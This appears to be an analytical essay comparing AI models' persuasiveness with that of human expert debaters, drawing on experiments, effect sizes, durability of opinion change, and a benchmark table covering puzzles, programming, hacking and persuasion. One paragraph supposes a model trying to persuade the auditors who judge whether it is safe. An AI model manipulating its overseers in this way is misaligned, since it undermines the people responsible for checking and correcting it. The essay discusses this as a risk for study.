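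Nobody has compared current models with experts in speech or face to face. IBM's system lost its spoken debate in 2019, but that result is weak evidence about models from 2025. The models' lead seems to depend heavily on how much text each side can produce. The human debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but people commonly speak at about 150, and a model would need two minutes to read an average reply aloud. A spoken contest might therefore remove most of the model's advantage in volume, although the model could still recall more facts than a person.

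### Persuading better and persuading anyone of anything

Warnings about superhuman persuasion often refer to something much stronger than outperforming human debaters. OpenAI's original critical level required a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their interests. No published experiment has come close to showing this.

In the most relevant new result, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy statement supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. But about half of the opponents still did not support the statement, even though they were paid to have the conversation. The statements were also ordinary policy proposals with respectable arguments on both sides. In a 2024 Anthropic study, readers hardly changed their views when Claude 2 argued against indisputable facts.

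Effects of 5 to 15 points show that models can be more persuasive than humans in a conversation, but they don't show that models can control what people believe. Most of the change had faded when researchers asked again five to ten months later. A general power over people's minds should also work across topics, but in the Google DeepMind studies, success with investments did not carry over to health.

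Some harms don't require superhuman persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which better persuasion could concentrate influence. If only rich campaigns, companies or governments have the best models, they gain an advantage over rivals with better arguments. If both sides have them, the advantage may pass to the companies that build the models, which can decide what positions a model will argue for. Developers already have some of this control, since GPT-5.2 mostly argued against conspiracy theories even when researchers told it to promote them. Cheap advocacy for small charities could instead spread influence more widely.

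A model trying to influence its own overseers would need even less persuasive ability. Political campaigns struggle to get voters to listen, but an auditor's job is to read what the model writes. The model would have to persuade only a few people, and only until they made their decision. Nobody in the expert experiments was judging whether a model was safe, so the results don't show how well a trained auditor would resist.

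### The case that the lead is only speed and volume

Skeptics can point to the tie between the debaters and the models that had to write at human length and speed. Their case is stronger because the slowed models tied despite writing about a quarter more text per conversation, about 350 words compared with 280 for the coached debaters. The models' messages were slightly shorter, at 55 words on average compared with 59, but their conversations lasted 6.4 turns on average compared with 4.7.

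The debaters were also handicapped because they could not type while waiting for a reply, as people can in ordinary chat. They had to write every message from scratch while the other person waited.

On this view, the models have not found a better way to change minds. Other data from the same experiments support this. Models used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, so they did not win by sounding more certain. When the researchers analyzed claims and words together, the number of claims was more closely linked to persuasion than the number of words. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on information.

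The reply is that deployed models do have speed and volume, and that speed counts as ability in other contests too. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for example, gives every team the same few hours, so a system that writes correct programs quickly has an advantage over slower students.

A program in the programming contest must pass the judges' tests, so producing more text doesn't help unless the text is right. But people in the persuasion experiments mostly could not spot the false claims, so producing more text can win an argument without making the case any better.

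### Whether persuasion stood out

In 2025, models' abilities ranged from far below the human average to far above it. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples, people averaged 60% and OpenAI's o3 model scored 3%. Yet in September an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals, one more than the best human team.

| Ability | System and date | AI result | Human or expert standard |
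|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | o3, 2025 | 3% | 60% on average |
| Competitive programming (ICPC) | OpenAI system, September 2025 | 12 of 12 problems | 11 for the best team |
| Hacking, single steps | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 11 of 12 challenges | Level of an experienced professional |
| Hacking, complete attacks | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 0 of 13 challenges | – |
| Persuasion in a quiz | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, February 2025 | 67.5% compliance | 59.9% for paid crowd workers |
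| Persuasion on UK policies | Several models, late 2025 | 13.9 points | 8.3 for elite debaters |

These results use different scales, so nobody can calculate which peak was highest, but persuasion was clearly one of several. When the OpenAI system won the programming contest, the evidence that models were more persuasive than humans came mainly from comparisons with crowd workers, whereas the programming teams it beat had qualified for a world final.

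Hacking also improved faster than persuasion in Google DeepMind's own tests. Gemini 2.5 solved 6 of the 12 hard single-step challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, passing an alert level that the company sets below its danger threshold. In the same report, persuasion showed no significant improvement and stayed well below its alert level. The alert levels concern potential harm, not superiority over humans, but the results don't suggest that persuasion was ahead of hacking.

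The timing is less clear, because models may have had this ability before there was evidence of it. Hackenburg and colleagues published their expert comparison in June 2026, but the contests with debaters took place in late 2025. The ability could be older still. In the team's earlier experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, and the August 2024 version moved it by 8.6, about as much as the elite debaters later did. This comparison is only suggestive, because the policy statements and participants were different. If the comparison holds, models matched champion debaters in typed conversation around the middle of 2024 and passed them by early 2025, when models still failed almost all the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

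That would support a modest version of Altman's prediction. Models became better than experts at one form of persuasion before they matched ordinary people at some other tasks. By the time the expert results appeared, though, the best models had also passed the human average on ARC-AGI-2, so the contrast was much weaker than a year earlier.

Models' persuasiveness varies by task and topic, so describing it as a single peak is misleading. The prompt that worked best for changing opinions on policy was the worst of eight at getting people to sign petitions, and Google DeepMind's models did worst on health. A model can be more persuasive than champion debaters on the state pension age while its ability to persuade a patient, a jury or a friend remains unmeasured.
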